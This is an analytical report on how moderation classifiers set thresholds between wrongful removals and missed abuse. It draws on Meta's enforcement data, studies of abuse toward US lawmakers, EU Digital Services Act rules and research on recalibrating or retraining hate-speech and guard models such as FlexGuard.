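A post that scores 2 on the severity scale looks about as severe as an ordinary insult. On this platform, it has only a 13% chance of breaking the rules, because some of the many permitted posts, such as banter between friends, look just as bad. If leaving up a violating post is ten times as bad as removing a permitted one, the platform should remove any post with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of breaking the rules, including this one. Counting a wrongful removal as 1, the expected loss is 0.87 for removing the post and 1.31 for leaving it up. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the platform should leave the post up.

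The table adds up the costs for all 10,000 posts, counting each wrongful removal as 1.

| | No filter | Boundary at 1 | Boundary at 2 | Boundary at 2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden posts missed | 200 | 32 | 100 | 166 |
| Permitted posts removed | 0 | 1,555 | 223 | 16 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | 200 | 1,587 | 323 | 182 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 2,000 | 1,875 | 1,223 | 1,676 |
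| Total cost if a miss costs 50 | 10,000 | 3,155 | 5,223 | 8,316 |

If missing a forbidden post is as bad as wrongly removing an allowed one, a filter with its threshold at 1 or 2 does more harm than no filter. The best threshold is then 2.95, which catches only 34 of the 200 forbidden posts. A threshold of 1 is right only if a miss is about fifty times as bad as a wrongful removal. No experiment can supply that ratio, so the platform has to choose it, and setting any threshold implies a choice even if nobody has discussed it.

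The rule also needs a probability that is correct for the platform. A classifier trained on equal numbers of insults and harmless posts would give the post in the example a score of 0.88, not 0.13, so a platform with a threshold of 50% would wrongly remove it.

A platform can reasonably use different thresholds for different kinds of abuse and different actions. Missing a death threat is worse than missing a sneer, which justifies acting on weaker evidence of a threat. Asking people to reconsider a comment, as Discourse does, harms an innocent writer much less than deleting the comment, so it can have a lower threshold. But it also stops less abuse, so the threshold should not be quite as low as the milder harm alone would suggest.

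### Who bears the mistakes?

The totals in the table count every mistake of the same kind as equally harmful, but these mistakes affect some people far more often than others.

Over-blocking falls heavily on people whose ordinary speech contains words that a classifier has learned to associate with abuse. Some speakers of African American English address friends with words that outsiders read as slurs, and some gay and transgender people call themselves by slurs they have reclaimed. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's Wikipedia-trained classifier wrongly flagged about three quarters of the normal tweets in its swearing topic, but that rate is at best a rough guide to errors on dialect or reclaimed slurs.

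Raising the threshold may do little for people who use slurs in a friendly way. In Fasching and Lelkes's test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored friendly sentences containing slurs against Black people above 0.85. If a platform using those scores raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, it would still remove such sentences but could let through some politely worded bigotry that it used to catch.

Under-blocking harms the targets of mild, repeated or implicit abuse. The same Wikipedia-trained classifier caught only about a quarter of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's corpus. At that rate, about 15 of every 20 such remarks sent to a woman would get past the filter.

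Repetition makes this worse, because most classifiers judge each post separately. Suppose someone gets 20 sneers in a week, with severities that centre on 1. A boundary at 1 stops about ten of them, while a boundary at 2 stops about three and lets about 17 through. Each sneer that gets through is a minor mistake under the cost rule, but receiving 17 may do much more than 17 times the harm of receiving one.

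Some groups suffer both kinds of mistake. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that systems that handle a language or its context poorly can remove both too much and too little. It wants companies to keep testing how well their systems work for the users most at risk.

### Meta raises its thresholds

Meta is the best-documented case of a platform deliberately changing its thresholds. In January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would generally wait for a user report before acting on less severe ones. The filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Meta relaxed some of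 its hate speech rules at the same time.

The announcement combined three changes. Meta allowed some posts it had previously banned, stopped searching for some it still banned, and required stronger evidence before removing the rest. Each change leaves more mild abuse online, and their effects are hard to separate afterwards.

The stated reason was over-blocking. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It was removing millions of pieces of content a day at the time. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review. The table shows its figures since then. Prevalence is Meta's estimate of the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content.

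| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of bullying on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | 0.07–0.08% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | rose, largely because of changes to reviewers' training and workflow |
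| Fourth quarter of 2025 | steady, except when a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | no notable change |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | no notable change |

The 75% figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the account of the bug from its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and the latest row from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

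A fall in mistaken removals is less impressive if total removals also fall. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly. If it then removes 500, 75 of them wrongly, it has halved its mistakes, but 15% of its removals are still wrong. Social Media Today made a similar objection to the 75% figure, pointing to a steep drop in the bullying content that Meta acted on in the second quarter of 2025.

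Precision does not have this problem, and it appears to have improved less. Between 80% and 90% of removals were correct in December 2024, and about 91% were correct on Facebook by mid-2026. The two estimates may not cover the same removals, since the earlier one excluded large-scale spam attacks and the later one covers most enforcement. Still, raising thresholds alone should increase precision, so the figures are consistent with what Meta said it had done.

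Meta also reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and for every 100 billion, a rate just under 0.1% would mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a single estimate for a whole platform, so the figure can't show whether speakers of a particular dialect lose more posts than everyone else.

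Precision doesn't measure how much harmful content a classifier misses, so the misses caused by higher thresholds have to be judged from prevalence, the share of views that go to harmful content. In Meta's early figures, the prevalence of bullying rose slightly, from roughly 6.5 to 7.5 views in every 10,000. Meta attributed this to a spike in sharing in March 2025. The rise later that year is partly due to how reviewers labelled the samples.

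The bullying figure has a larger gap. According to the bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, it includes only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without a deeper understanding of context or meaning. A sarcastic "Great argument!" at the end of a month-long bullying campaign would not count. Higher thresholds could therefore let through much more implicit and repeated abuse without changing the published prevalence.

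### Did abuse increase?

The strongest evidence against Meta's account comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. It analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

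But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Dividing by those totals gives a different picture:

| | Comments before | Comments after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
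| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

The number of comments matters to the lawmakers, and it tripled. But the rate is more useful as evidence about Meta's filters, and it rose by about 28%.

The rates of threats and hate rose by about 70% while the rate of bullying stayed flat, although bullying should have risen most if Meta had only stopped catching mild violations. Relaxed rules could explain some of the extra hate, but not the threats, which are the kind of severe violation that Meta said it would keep looking for. Perhaps its filters let more threats through, or perhaps American politics became angrier in those months. Meta had also begun to recommend more political posts, which may have brought different people into the comments. Without figures from another platform over the same period, we can't tell these explanations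 apart.

The labels add some uncertainty. CCDH labelled the comments with two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, and reported that manual checks found them about 79% accurate. That figure probably covers only the comments the models flagged, because a 21% error rate across all the comments would mean about 1.6 million wrong labels, far more than the 102,000 comments labelled abusive. If so, it doesn't measure how much abuse the models missed.

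The Anti-Defamation League, which monitors antisemitism, found that antisemitic comments to Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to nearly 30 after early February 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. This finding has the same weakness, because more comments of every kind could account for part of the increase. Meta rejects the claim that its changes fuelled antisemitism, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, and says the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

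I find the numbers on removals more persuasive than the numbers on comments. Ynetnews reports, from Meta's own data, that Meta's automated systems removed 35 million pieces of harmful content in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after, a drop of 17.8 million. If 10% to 20% of the earlier removals were mistakes, eliminating all 3.5 to 7 million of them would still leave more than 10 million missing removals that would have been correct under the old rules. This estimate assumes that the error rate for this content was close to the overall rate and that people posted about as much of it as before. The new rules may also have permitted some of those posts. Even so, I doubt that the drop consisted only of avoided mistakes.

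User reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million over the same period, which did not fill the gap. Reporting may not achieve much either. In a study of antisemitic posts, platforms removed about 19% of those that users had formally flagged and 18% of those that nobody had, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*. If people tend to report the worst posts, the effect of a report might be even smaller than that one-point difference.

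### A choice or an accident?

Meta announced that it would accept more misses in exchange for fewer wrongful removals, so people can dispute how it weighed the two kinds of error. But a shift caused by training data may go unnoticed, because the rules and the operating threshold stay the same while the classifier starts to pass insults that it used to flag.

When a moderation system starts leaving milder abuse up, outsiders can't tell why. The company can find out by keeping a fixed set of posts and running each version of the system on them. If someone raised the operating threshold, the posts' scores stay the same but fewer are high enough for removal. If new training data moved the boundary, the scores change. If the company rewrote its rules, trained reviewers who apply the new ones will label some of the posts differently.

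The distinction has become more important since March 2026, when Meta announced that it would move to more advanced AI systems. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) stresses that the rules would stay the same and only their enforcement would change. Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by June large language models were handling about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and that Meta aimed for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year.

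The models were trained partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Appeals are a selective collection in the sense used earlier, because most come from people whose posts Meta has removed. They would therefore contain few of the insults and coded remarks that the old systems ignored. If the models learned mainly from appeals, they would have little guidance about posts just below the old threshold. Meta's policies and other training examples may well supply that guidance, but Meta hasn't published enough about the training to check.

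Changing the underlying model could also move the threshold, since Sachdeva and Boudol found that language models differ in how readily they flag hateful comments. According to heise online, Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

Meta's test results are encouraging but inconclusive. The company says its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If "errors" means wrongful removals, a moved threshold can't fully explain both improvements, because it would improve one number and worsen the other. However, these are averages, which could hide worse performance in some categories. The detailed results Meta published in March cover scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation. For solicitation, its systems caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60%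 fewer mistakes. The detailed results don't cover bullying or hate speech, where the threshold is most often disputed.

Some Meta employees think the company is rolling out AI moderation too fast, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputes that it is doing this to save money, although the Financial Times expects savings of billions of dollars a year.

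A wrongful restriction can do harm that reversing it doesn't undo, whether or not a misplaced threshold caused it. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, during a national day of action. Wallace recounts that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and a day later said that its security systems had detected someone using an AI tool to read profiles and posts. Neither explanation concerned how offensive the posts were. The account was down for only about 90 minutes, but this was at the height of the events, and restoring it later could not make up for the time the organisers had lost.

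During Brazil's presidential election, President Lula's campaign complained of restrictions on its reach, and Meta then told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Most users have no such guarantee. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI, whereas Meta said in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if a person sees the case only after an automated system has rejected the first appeal.

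### Free expression and the monitoring of hate

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has long worried about over-blocking. In April 2020, when platforms were rapidly automating moderation during the pandemic, it argued that the new processes should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026) acknowledge in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the change was not temporary. In the second part of their series, they argue that accountability must keep pace, opening with leaked Meta documents about mistakes by the algorithms that searched for terrorist content.

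When Meta announced its changes in 2025, EFF thought the plans to reduce automated mistakes and add staff for appeals could, if sincere, protect both free expression and marginalised users. But it strongly condemned Meta for newly allowing some anti-LGBTQ+ speech. In this report's terms, EFF objected much more to the change in the rules than to a higher threshold for enforcing them.

CyberWell, a Tel Aviv nonprofit that monitors antisemitism and is one of Meta's trusted partners, is more worried about what filters miss. Its comment to the Oversight Board, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" next to a juice box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. The video celebrates genocide, so it belongs near the top of any severity scale, but it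 contains no slur. A lower threshold would help only if the classifier scored the video higher than millions of harmless posts about juice.

For this reason, CyberWell (2026) welcomes language models that can go beyond lists of slurs and consider context. It recommends that platforms involve subject-matter experts in training and testing, check how well their systems handle dialects, slang and irony, and pass difficult cases to people. CyberWell develops datasets and evaluation tools, so it would benefit if platforms took the advice about experts. The advice may still be right, because a general annotator might not recognise something like the juice box.

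Both organisations want platforms to be more open about their systems, and both accept that automated moderation will continue. Better recognition of context would satisfy both, because it would reduce both misses and wrongful removals. They are likely to disagree about posts that remain uncertain even after these improvements. If a post has a 30% chance of being hateful, someone who thinks a wrongful removal is as bad as a miss should leave it up, while someone who thinks a miss is five times as bad should remove it.

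Appeals, which EFF emphasises, also correct mistakes unevenly. A person whose post is removed usually has a reason to complain, while the target of a coded insult that is left up may never see it or may have given up reporting such things.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish some of the information that both groups want. Under Article 15, most online services must report on their moderation at least once a year. Services that use automated tools must describe the tools, their precise purposes, any safeguards, and indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error. Services must also report how many complaints they received and how often they reversed their decisions.

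Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. This could reveal that a system works well in English and badly in Maltese, but not that it works badly for a dialect or for people who use reclaimed slurs.

The Act does not specify whether the error rate should cover wrongful removals, misses or both, and the figure varies greatly with the choice. On the platform at the start of this section, the filter with its boundary at 2 wrongly removes 2.3% of permitted posts and misses 50% of forbidden ones, and 69% of the posts it removes are permitted. Any of these figures could reasonably be called its error rate. A company might also count only the removals it reversed after an appeal. If it wrongly removed 150 posts out of 1,000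 but only 30 of the affected users appealed, it could report an error rate of at most 3%.

The Act also gives individuals some protection. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post must tell the user why and whether it used automated tools to find the post or make the decision. Article 20 requires an internal complaints system, which people can also use if they reported a post and the platform left it up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not leave them entirely to automated tools.

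## Can the threshold be corrected without starting again?

A company whose classifier lets through too many insults has several options short of building a new one. Which of them will work depends on whether the boundary was misplaced by the label cut-point, a gap in severity between the offensive and harmless training texts, or the class share. The table first lists remedies that leave the classifier unchanged, then three that require more training, and finally one that replaces the classifier with a large language model.

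| Remedy | What it needs | Repairs the label cut-point? | Repairs a gap in severity? | Repairs the class share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the operating threshold | A sample labelled under the platform's policy | If mild abuse outscores harmless text | If mild abuse outscores harmless text | Yes |
| Correct for class share | The platform's class share, or an estimate | No | No | Yes |
| Train on graded severity | Severity grades for the training texts | Yes, with a new threshold | Only if the texts include mild abuse | Yes, with a new threshold |
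| Retrain on the platform's posts | Hundreds or thousands of labelled posts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on several corpora | Corpora with different definitions | Partly | If one corpus has what another lacks | No |
| Put the policy in the prompt | A written policy and a large language model | If the model reads the policy as intended | Mostly avoids the problem | Mostly avoids the problem |

### Resetting the operating threshold

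Take the platform from the earlier examples, which forbids insults, and the classifier trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless posts. Its log-odds are $4v - 8$, so with a threshold of 0.5 it passes half of the forbidden posts. Suppose the company labels 1,000 posts under its own policy and finds that 100 are forbidden. It considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, and tries four thresholds on the sample:

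| Threshold | Forbidden posts caught (of 100) | Permitted posts flagged (of 900) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 21 | 471 |
| 0.1 | 71 | 66 | 327 |
| 0.02 | 83 | 137 | 290 |
| 0.005 | 91 | 224 | 305 |

The best of these is 0.02, which corresponds to a severity of 1.03. A classifier trained on equal numbers of insults and harmless posts has its boundary at 1, so the company has undone almost all of the effect of training on threats. Without the labelled sample, few people would choose a threshold this low, because it flags posts that the classifier gives a 98% probability of being harmless.

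Resetting the threshold works here regardless of what moved the boundary, because the score always rises with severity. A classifier trained on insults and one trained on threats would rank the platform's posts in the same order and differ only in where they put the cutoff.

A random sample may contain too little abuse to measure recall accurately. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and found that 27 broke its rules, counting every kind of violation. With only 27 forbidden posts, a measured recall of 83% could easily be off by 14 percentage points. Labelling extra posts with scores near the likely threshold takes less work than enlarging the random sample. These posts are then given less weight in the totals to correct for choosing them deliberately.

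### When no threshold works

Suppose the classifier learned from annotators who all considered insults harmless. It scores 100 insults and 900 harmless posts at about 0.01, in no particular order. A threshold low enough to catch 50 of the insults would also flag about 450 of the harmless posts.

Lowering the threshold can fail when annotators disagree and the majority decides the label. In the earlier example of lenient labelling, insults had a 12% chance of an offensive label and harmless posts a 0.2% chance, so a threshold of 0.05 would separate them. But if ten annotators each have a 12% chance of objecting to an insult and the majority decides, only about 4 insults in 10,000 get an offensive label. The labels then contain almost none of the information needed to separate insults from harmless posts.

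Guard models seem to have this problem. Ding and colleagues chose a new threshold for each of FlexBench's three rules and published the scores both with these thresholds and with the models' original verdicts. The table shows F1 on chatbots' answers before and after the change. Qwen3Guard's "before" figure comes from the better of its two modes.

| Model | Strict rule | Moderate rule | Loose rule |
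|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 70.59 → 69.16 | 82.20 → 81.16 | 80.69 → 79.52 |
| WildGuard-7B | 66.67 → 66.67 | 77.54 → 54.55 | 74.93 → 74.61 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 59.35 → 66.67 | 70.48 → 70.48 | 69.65 → 69.65 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 69.05 → 74.80 | 79.97 → 78.35 | 77.18 → 76.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF-8B | 60.79 → 74.54 | 72.06 → 81.96 | 68.79 → 74.15 |

Ding and colleagues moved the threshold on the probability of "unsafe" for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and LlamaGuard3. This improved only LlamaGuard3's score under the strict rule, and only to the score for flagging everything. BingoGuard and PKU-SafeRLHF also grade severity, and for these the researchers moved the lowest grade that counts as unsafe. This raised BingoGuard's score under the strict rule by 6 points and PKU-SafeRLHF's by 14. Resetting the threshold helped somewhat more on questions, where Qwen3Guard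 scored about 4 points higher under the moderate rule than it did in its better mode.

Yin and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training objective, which fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe" without any information about severity. Their own model, BingoGuard, can grade severity without using that information in its verdicts. It flags only 19% of the mildest harmful answers as unsafe, yet it reaches an F1 of 73.0 for that level when asked to grade severity.

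### Correcting for class share

A company that knows only how common abuse is on its platform can still correct an error caused by class share. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker explained how to apply the correction described earlier, which rescales a classifier's probabilities to fit the new class share. If half the training texts were offensive and a tenth of the platform's posts are, the correction divides the odds that a text is offensive by nine. A post then needs an original score of 0.9 to reach a corrected probability of 0.5, so applying the correction is the same as raising the operating threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

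If the company doesn't know the share of offensive posts, it can estimate it from the scores. Suppose a classifier trained on a balanced corpus gives 200 of 1,000 posts a score of 0.9 and the other 800 a score of 0.1. The average score, 0.26, is a first estimate of the share. Correcting for a share of 26% lowers the scores to 0.76 and 0.04, which average 0.18. This average becomes the next estimate. Correcting the original scores for 18% gives an average of 0.15, and after more rounds the estimate settles at 0.125. This is correct if the classifier gives the high score to 90% of offensive posts and 10% of harmless ones, because it would then give that score to $0.9 \times 125 + 0.1 \times 875 = 200$ posts.

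Saerens and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a neural network trained on 500 examples of each class. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, they estimated its share at 14.7%, and the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%.

Researchers still count this among the best methods, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* states that the method needs a well-calibrated classifier. For example, about 70% of the texts that the classifier scores at 0.7 should be offensive. Overconfident classifiers need recalibrating first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* describes experiments in which recalibration followed by this method worked better than retraining with reweighted examples.

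The correction also assumes that the texts within each class are like those in the training data, and it can make the results worse if they are not. On the platform that forbids insults, the classifier trained on balanced threats flags about 7% of posts. It would normally catch 98% of offensive texts, so someone working back from the number of flags would conclude that only 5% of posts are forbidden. The real figure is 10%, but half of the forbidden posts are too mild for the classifier to flag. Correcting for a share of 5% raises the boundary from 2 to 2.74 and cuts recall from 50% to 23%.

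Even with the true share of 10%, recall would fall to 29%, because the two errors in this classifier's training data had nearly cancelled each other out and the correction removes only one of them.

### Training on graded severity

If the scores don't distinguish mild abuse from harmless text, the classifier has to learn the difference. Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard on severity scores instead of yes-or-no labels. A language model supplied the scores because people had not graded the training texts, which come from two existing safety corpora, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix.

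This model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, followed a rubric that divides the scale into five tiers of 20 points, from benign to extreme. To score a question, it started from the middle of a tier and added points for things like clear intent or a dominant harmful theme. Ding and colleagues chose Doubao because, on 1,000 test items, it agreed with human annotators more often than DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5 did. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the severity tiers people assigned to questions and 0.81 with those they assigned to answers.

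The next step adjusts the scores to agree with the corpora's original labels. If the language model gave a text a score of $r'$, the adjusted score is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0.4\,r' & \text{if the original label was safe} \\ 40 + 0.6\,r' & \text{if it was unsafe} \end{cases}$$

A safe text therefore ends up between 0 and 40, and an unsafe one between 40 and 100. The purpose is to correct the language model when it misreads the rubric. However, the original labels have a cut-point of their own, and the adjustment brings it along:

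| Score from the language model | Tier | Adjusted score if labelled safe | Adjusted score if labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Benign | 4 | 46 |
| 30 | Low | 12 | 58 |
| 50 | Moderate | 20 | 70 |
| 70 | High | 28 | 82 |
| 90 | Extreme | 36 | 94 |

For the same text, the two labels lead to scores at least 40 points apart. A mild insult with a score of 30 becomes benign if the old annotators labelled it safe and moderate if they didn't, so it leaves the low tier either way. The only texts that end up between 20 and 40 are those the language model scored above 50 and the annotators labelled safe. If both source corpora had lenient labels, FlexGuard would learn that mild abuse is benign, which is the error that graded training was supposed to avoid.

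It is unclear how much harm this does. Agreement with human annotators rose after the adjustment, from 69.9% to 72.1% for questions and from 63.2% to 65.1% for answers. This rise would be surprising if the adjustment had moved every text out of the low tier, so perhaps the team adjusted only scores that conflicted with the labels. Adjusting only scores that conflict greatly with the labels, such as a score of 90 for a text labelled safe, would carry over less of the old cut-point.

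FlexGuard then trains in two stages. It starts as Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, and first learns to imitate written explanations that end in a category of harm and a score. In the second stage, it produces eight attempts for each text, and reinforcement learning favours the attempts with higher rewards. The right category earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. The reward for the score is

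$$2 - \frac{4\,|\text{error}|}{\text{largest possible error}}$$

If the target is 60, the largest possible error is 60. A score of 45 earns $2 - 4 \times 15/60 = 1$ point, while a score of 0 loses 2. The reward therefore depends on how far FlexGuard's score is from the target, even when that score falls on the correct side of a given threshold.

A company using FlexGuard can choose its threshold from the rubric (20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one, 60 for a loose one) or try every value on a small labelled sample and keep the one with the highest F1. On FlexBench, the rubric's thresholds, which require no labels from the company, give average F1 scores of 80.3 for questions and 78.7 for answers, slightly below the 81.8 and 80.3 from thresholds chosen on a labelled sample.

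The best competitors in the main comparison averaged 77.3 on questions (Doubao-1.8) and 77.4 on answers (GPT-5). The paper's text reports that FlexGuard improves on GPT-5 by 9.64% on answers, but its table implies about 3.7%. FlexGuard's main advantage is consistency. On questions, it beats Qwen3Guard, the best other model under the strict rule, by only 1 point under that rule but by 11 points under the loose rule.

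FlexGuard's training used much the same rubric that defines FlexBench's tiers, so FlexBench suits it. On other benchmarks with their own labels, FlexGuard averaged 84.0 on questions, the same as Qwen3Guard in loose mode and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4. On answers it had the highest average, 88.3, less than a point ahead of Qwen3Guard.

Ding and colleagues also trained reduced versions. The table shows each version's average F1 over the three FlexBench rules, with its worst score in brackets.

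| Training | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels, with thresholds reset | 64.3 (59.5) | 64.6 (56.2) |
| Random scores, low for safe texts and high for unsafe ones | 64.6 (51.9) | 58.5 (46.7) |
| Adjusted rubric scores, first stage only | 77.9 (72.3) | 77.7 (74.1) |
| Both stages, but rewards only for the category | 69.7 (59.6) | 65.8 (56.4) |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.8 (78.3) | 80.3 (75.8) |

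The comparison with random scores is the best evidence that severity grades help. The version trained on random scores from 0 to 100 did no better than the one trained on yes-or-no labels, so a 0-to-100 score doesn't help by itself. Replacing the random scores with rubric scores raised the averages by 13 and 19 points. The figures for rubric scores without the adjustment can't show whether the adjustment helped, because the worst score they give for questions is higher than the average, which is impossible.

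Grading can't make up for missing texts, however. If a corpus contains only threats and library notices, the language model will score the threats high and the notices low, and the classifier will still have no examples of insults.

### Retraining on the platform's own posts

Training the old classifier further on newly labelled posts from the platform can address all three causes at once, because the labels, the severity of the texts and the class share then all come from that platform. However, the classifier may forget what it learned before.

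Ren and colleagues' OLID-trained classifier scored a macro-F1 of only 0.431 on MLMA's English tweets. They then continued training it on 500 other tweets from MLMA. Its score on MLMA rose to 0.510, but its score on OLID fell from 0.795 to 0.435. The latter figure is the average of three runs with different samples, which scored 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248.

The retrained classifier scores only 0.04 above the 0.469 it would get by flagging every tweet, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. Retraining on 50 or 200 tweets sometimes produced a classifier that gave every tweet the majority label. Something similar probably happened in the worst OLID run, which scored 0.248, close to the 0.218 that flagging every tweet would score. A sample of 500 MLMA tweets has only about 59 harmless ones, so the classifier had few examples from which to learn what to pass.

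Mixing the old data with the new reduces the forgetting. Ren and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, using half of MLMA's tweets in English, French and Arabic:

| Training | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| 500 tweets in the target language | 0.435 (after English) | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| OLID and MLMA merged | 0.763 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
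| Merged, with the languages more evenly balanced | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| Continued training on MLMA, plus some OLID tweets | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

These methods lowered the OLID score by 3.2 to 4.1 points instead of 36. They also improved the English score, though it stayed within 0.07 of the baseline that flags every post. The French and Arabic scores improved much more, perhaps partly because the original classifier had never trained on offensive posts in those languages.

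The last method also reduced the classifier's recall on OLID from 67.9% to 50.0%. This was unexpected, because MLMA is mostly offensive and training on it should have lowered the threshold. The classifier may have learned to recognise which corpus a tweet came from, and to label tweets as abusive if they looked like MLMA's and harmless otherwise. A platform that merges its own posts with an older corpus could have the same problem without noticing, because a classifier relying on topic and style would still do well on both test sets.

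### One classifier with several definitions

In *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning*, Yuan and Rizoiu (2025) built a classifier that keeps each corpus's definitions separate. A single BERT model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a small separate network for each corpus turns those numbers into that corpus's labels. When the Davidson network makes a mistake, training adjusts that network and the shared BERT model, but not the network for Waseem and Hovy's corpus. One network can therefore label an insult "offensive" while the other labels it "neither".

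They tested the classifier on each of nine corpora after training it on the other eight. A new corpus has no network of its own, so they trained an extra network on the merged yes-or-no labels of the eight. The table compares its macro-F1 with that of the best classifier trained on only one other corpus.

| Test corpus | Best single corpus | Eight corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.635 | 0.682 |
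| HatEval | 0.586 | 0.645 |
| Stormfront (a neo-Nazi forum) | 0.565 | 0.683 |
| Reddit | 0.838 | 0.846 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.605 | 0.380 |

The shared classifier beat every single-corpus classifier on seven of the nine corpora. These tests compare training on eight corpora with training on one, so the improvement may come from more varied text rather than from keeping the definitions apart. The failure on Waseem and Hovy's corpus makes sense because most of the other corpora count abuse as offensive even if it is neither racist nor sexist. Another table in the paper gives 0.50 for this test, which is still worse than 0.605. A network trained on merged labels learns a compromise between the corpora's cut-points, which won't suit a platform with unusual rules.

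Such a platform would need to label some posts and train its own network. Yuan and Rizoiu found that including part of the target corpus in training raised the score on HatEval from 0.645 to 0.753. Adding other corpora to the target's own training data improved results on all nine target corpora, but most of the benefit came from the first five added.

The ninth corpus, tweets by 15 American public figures, shows how badly a compromise can fit. The classifier trained on the other eight flagged 10,170 of these tweets, but annotators judged 8,230 of those neutral, so its precision was only 19%. Yuan and Rizoiu conclude that the classifier flags too readily. They had also made the rarer classes more common during training, which would normally lower the boundary.

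But the classifier probably missed a lot too. It caught 82% of the hateful and abusive tweets in the labelled sample, but that sample included every tweet it had flagged and only about 10,000 of the 295,000 it had passed. Annotators found abuse in 4.2% of those 10,000. If the rest were similar, the classifier passed more than 12,000 abusive tweets and its recall was about 14%. Moving the threshold can't fix low precision and low recall together. Unreliable labels may also explain some of the errors, since the annotators' agreement was very low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.124).

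### Putting the policy in the prompt

All the classifiers described so far learn the policy indirectly, from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two language models that take a written policy as input, along with the text to be judged, and output a verdict and their reasoning. If a platform decides to allow mild insults, it can edit the policy without retraining the model. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of policies for teenagers as ready-made prompts (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

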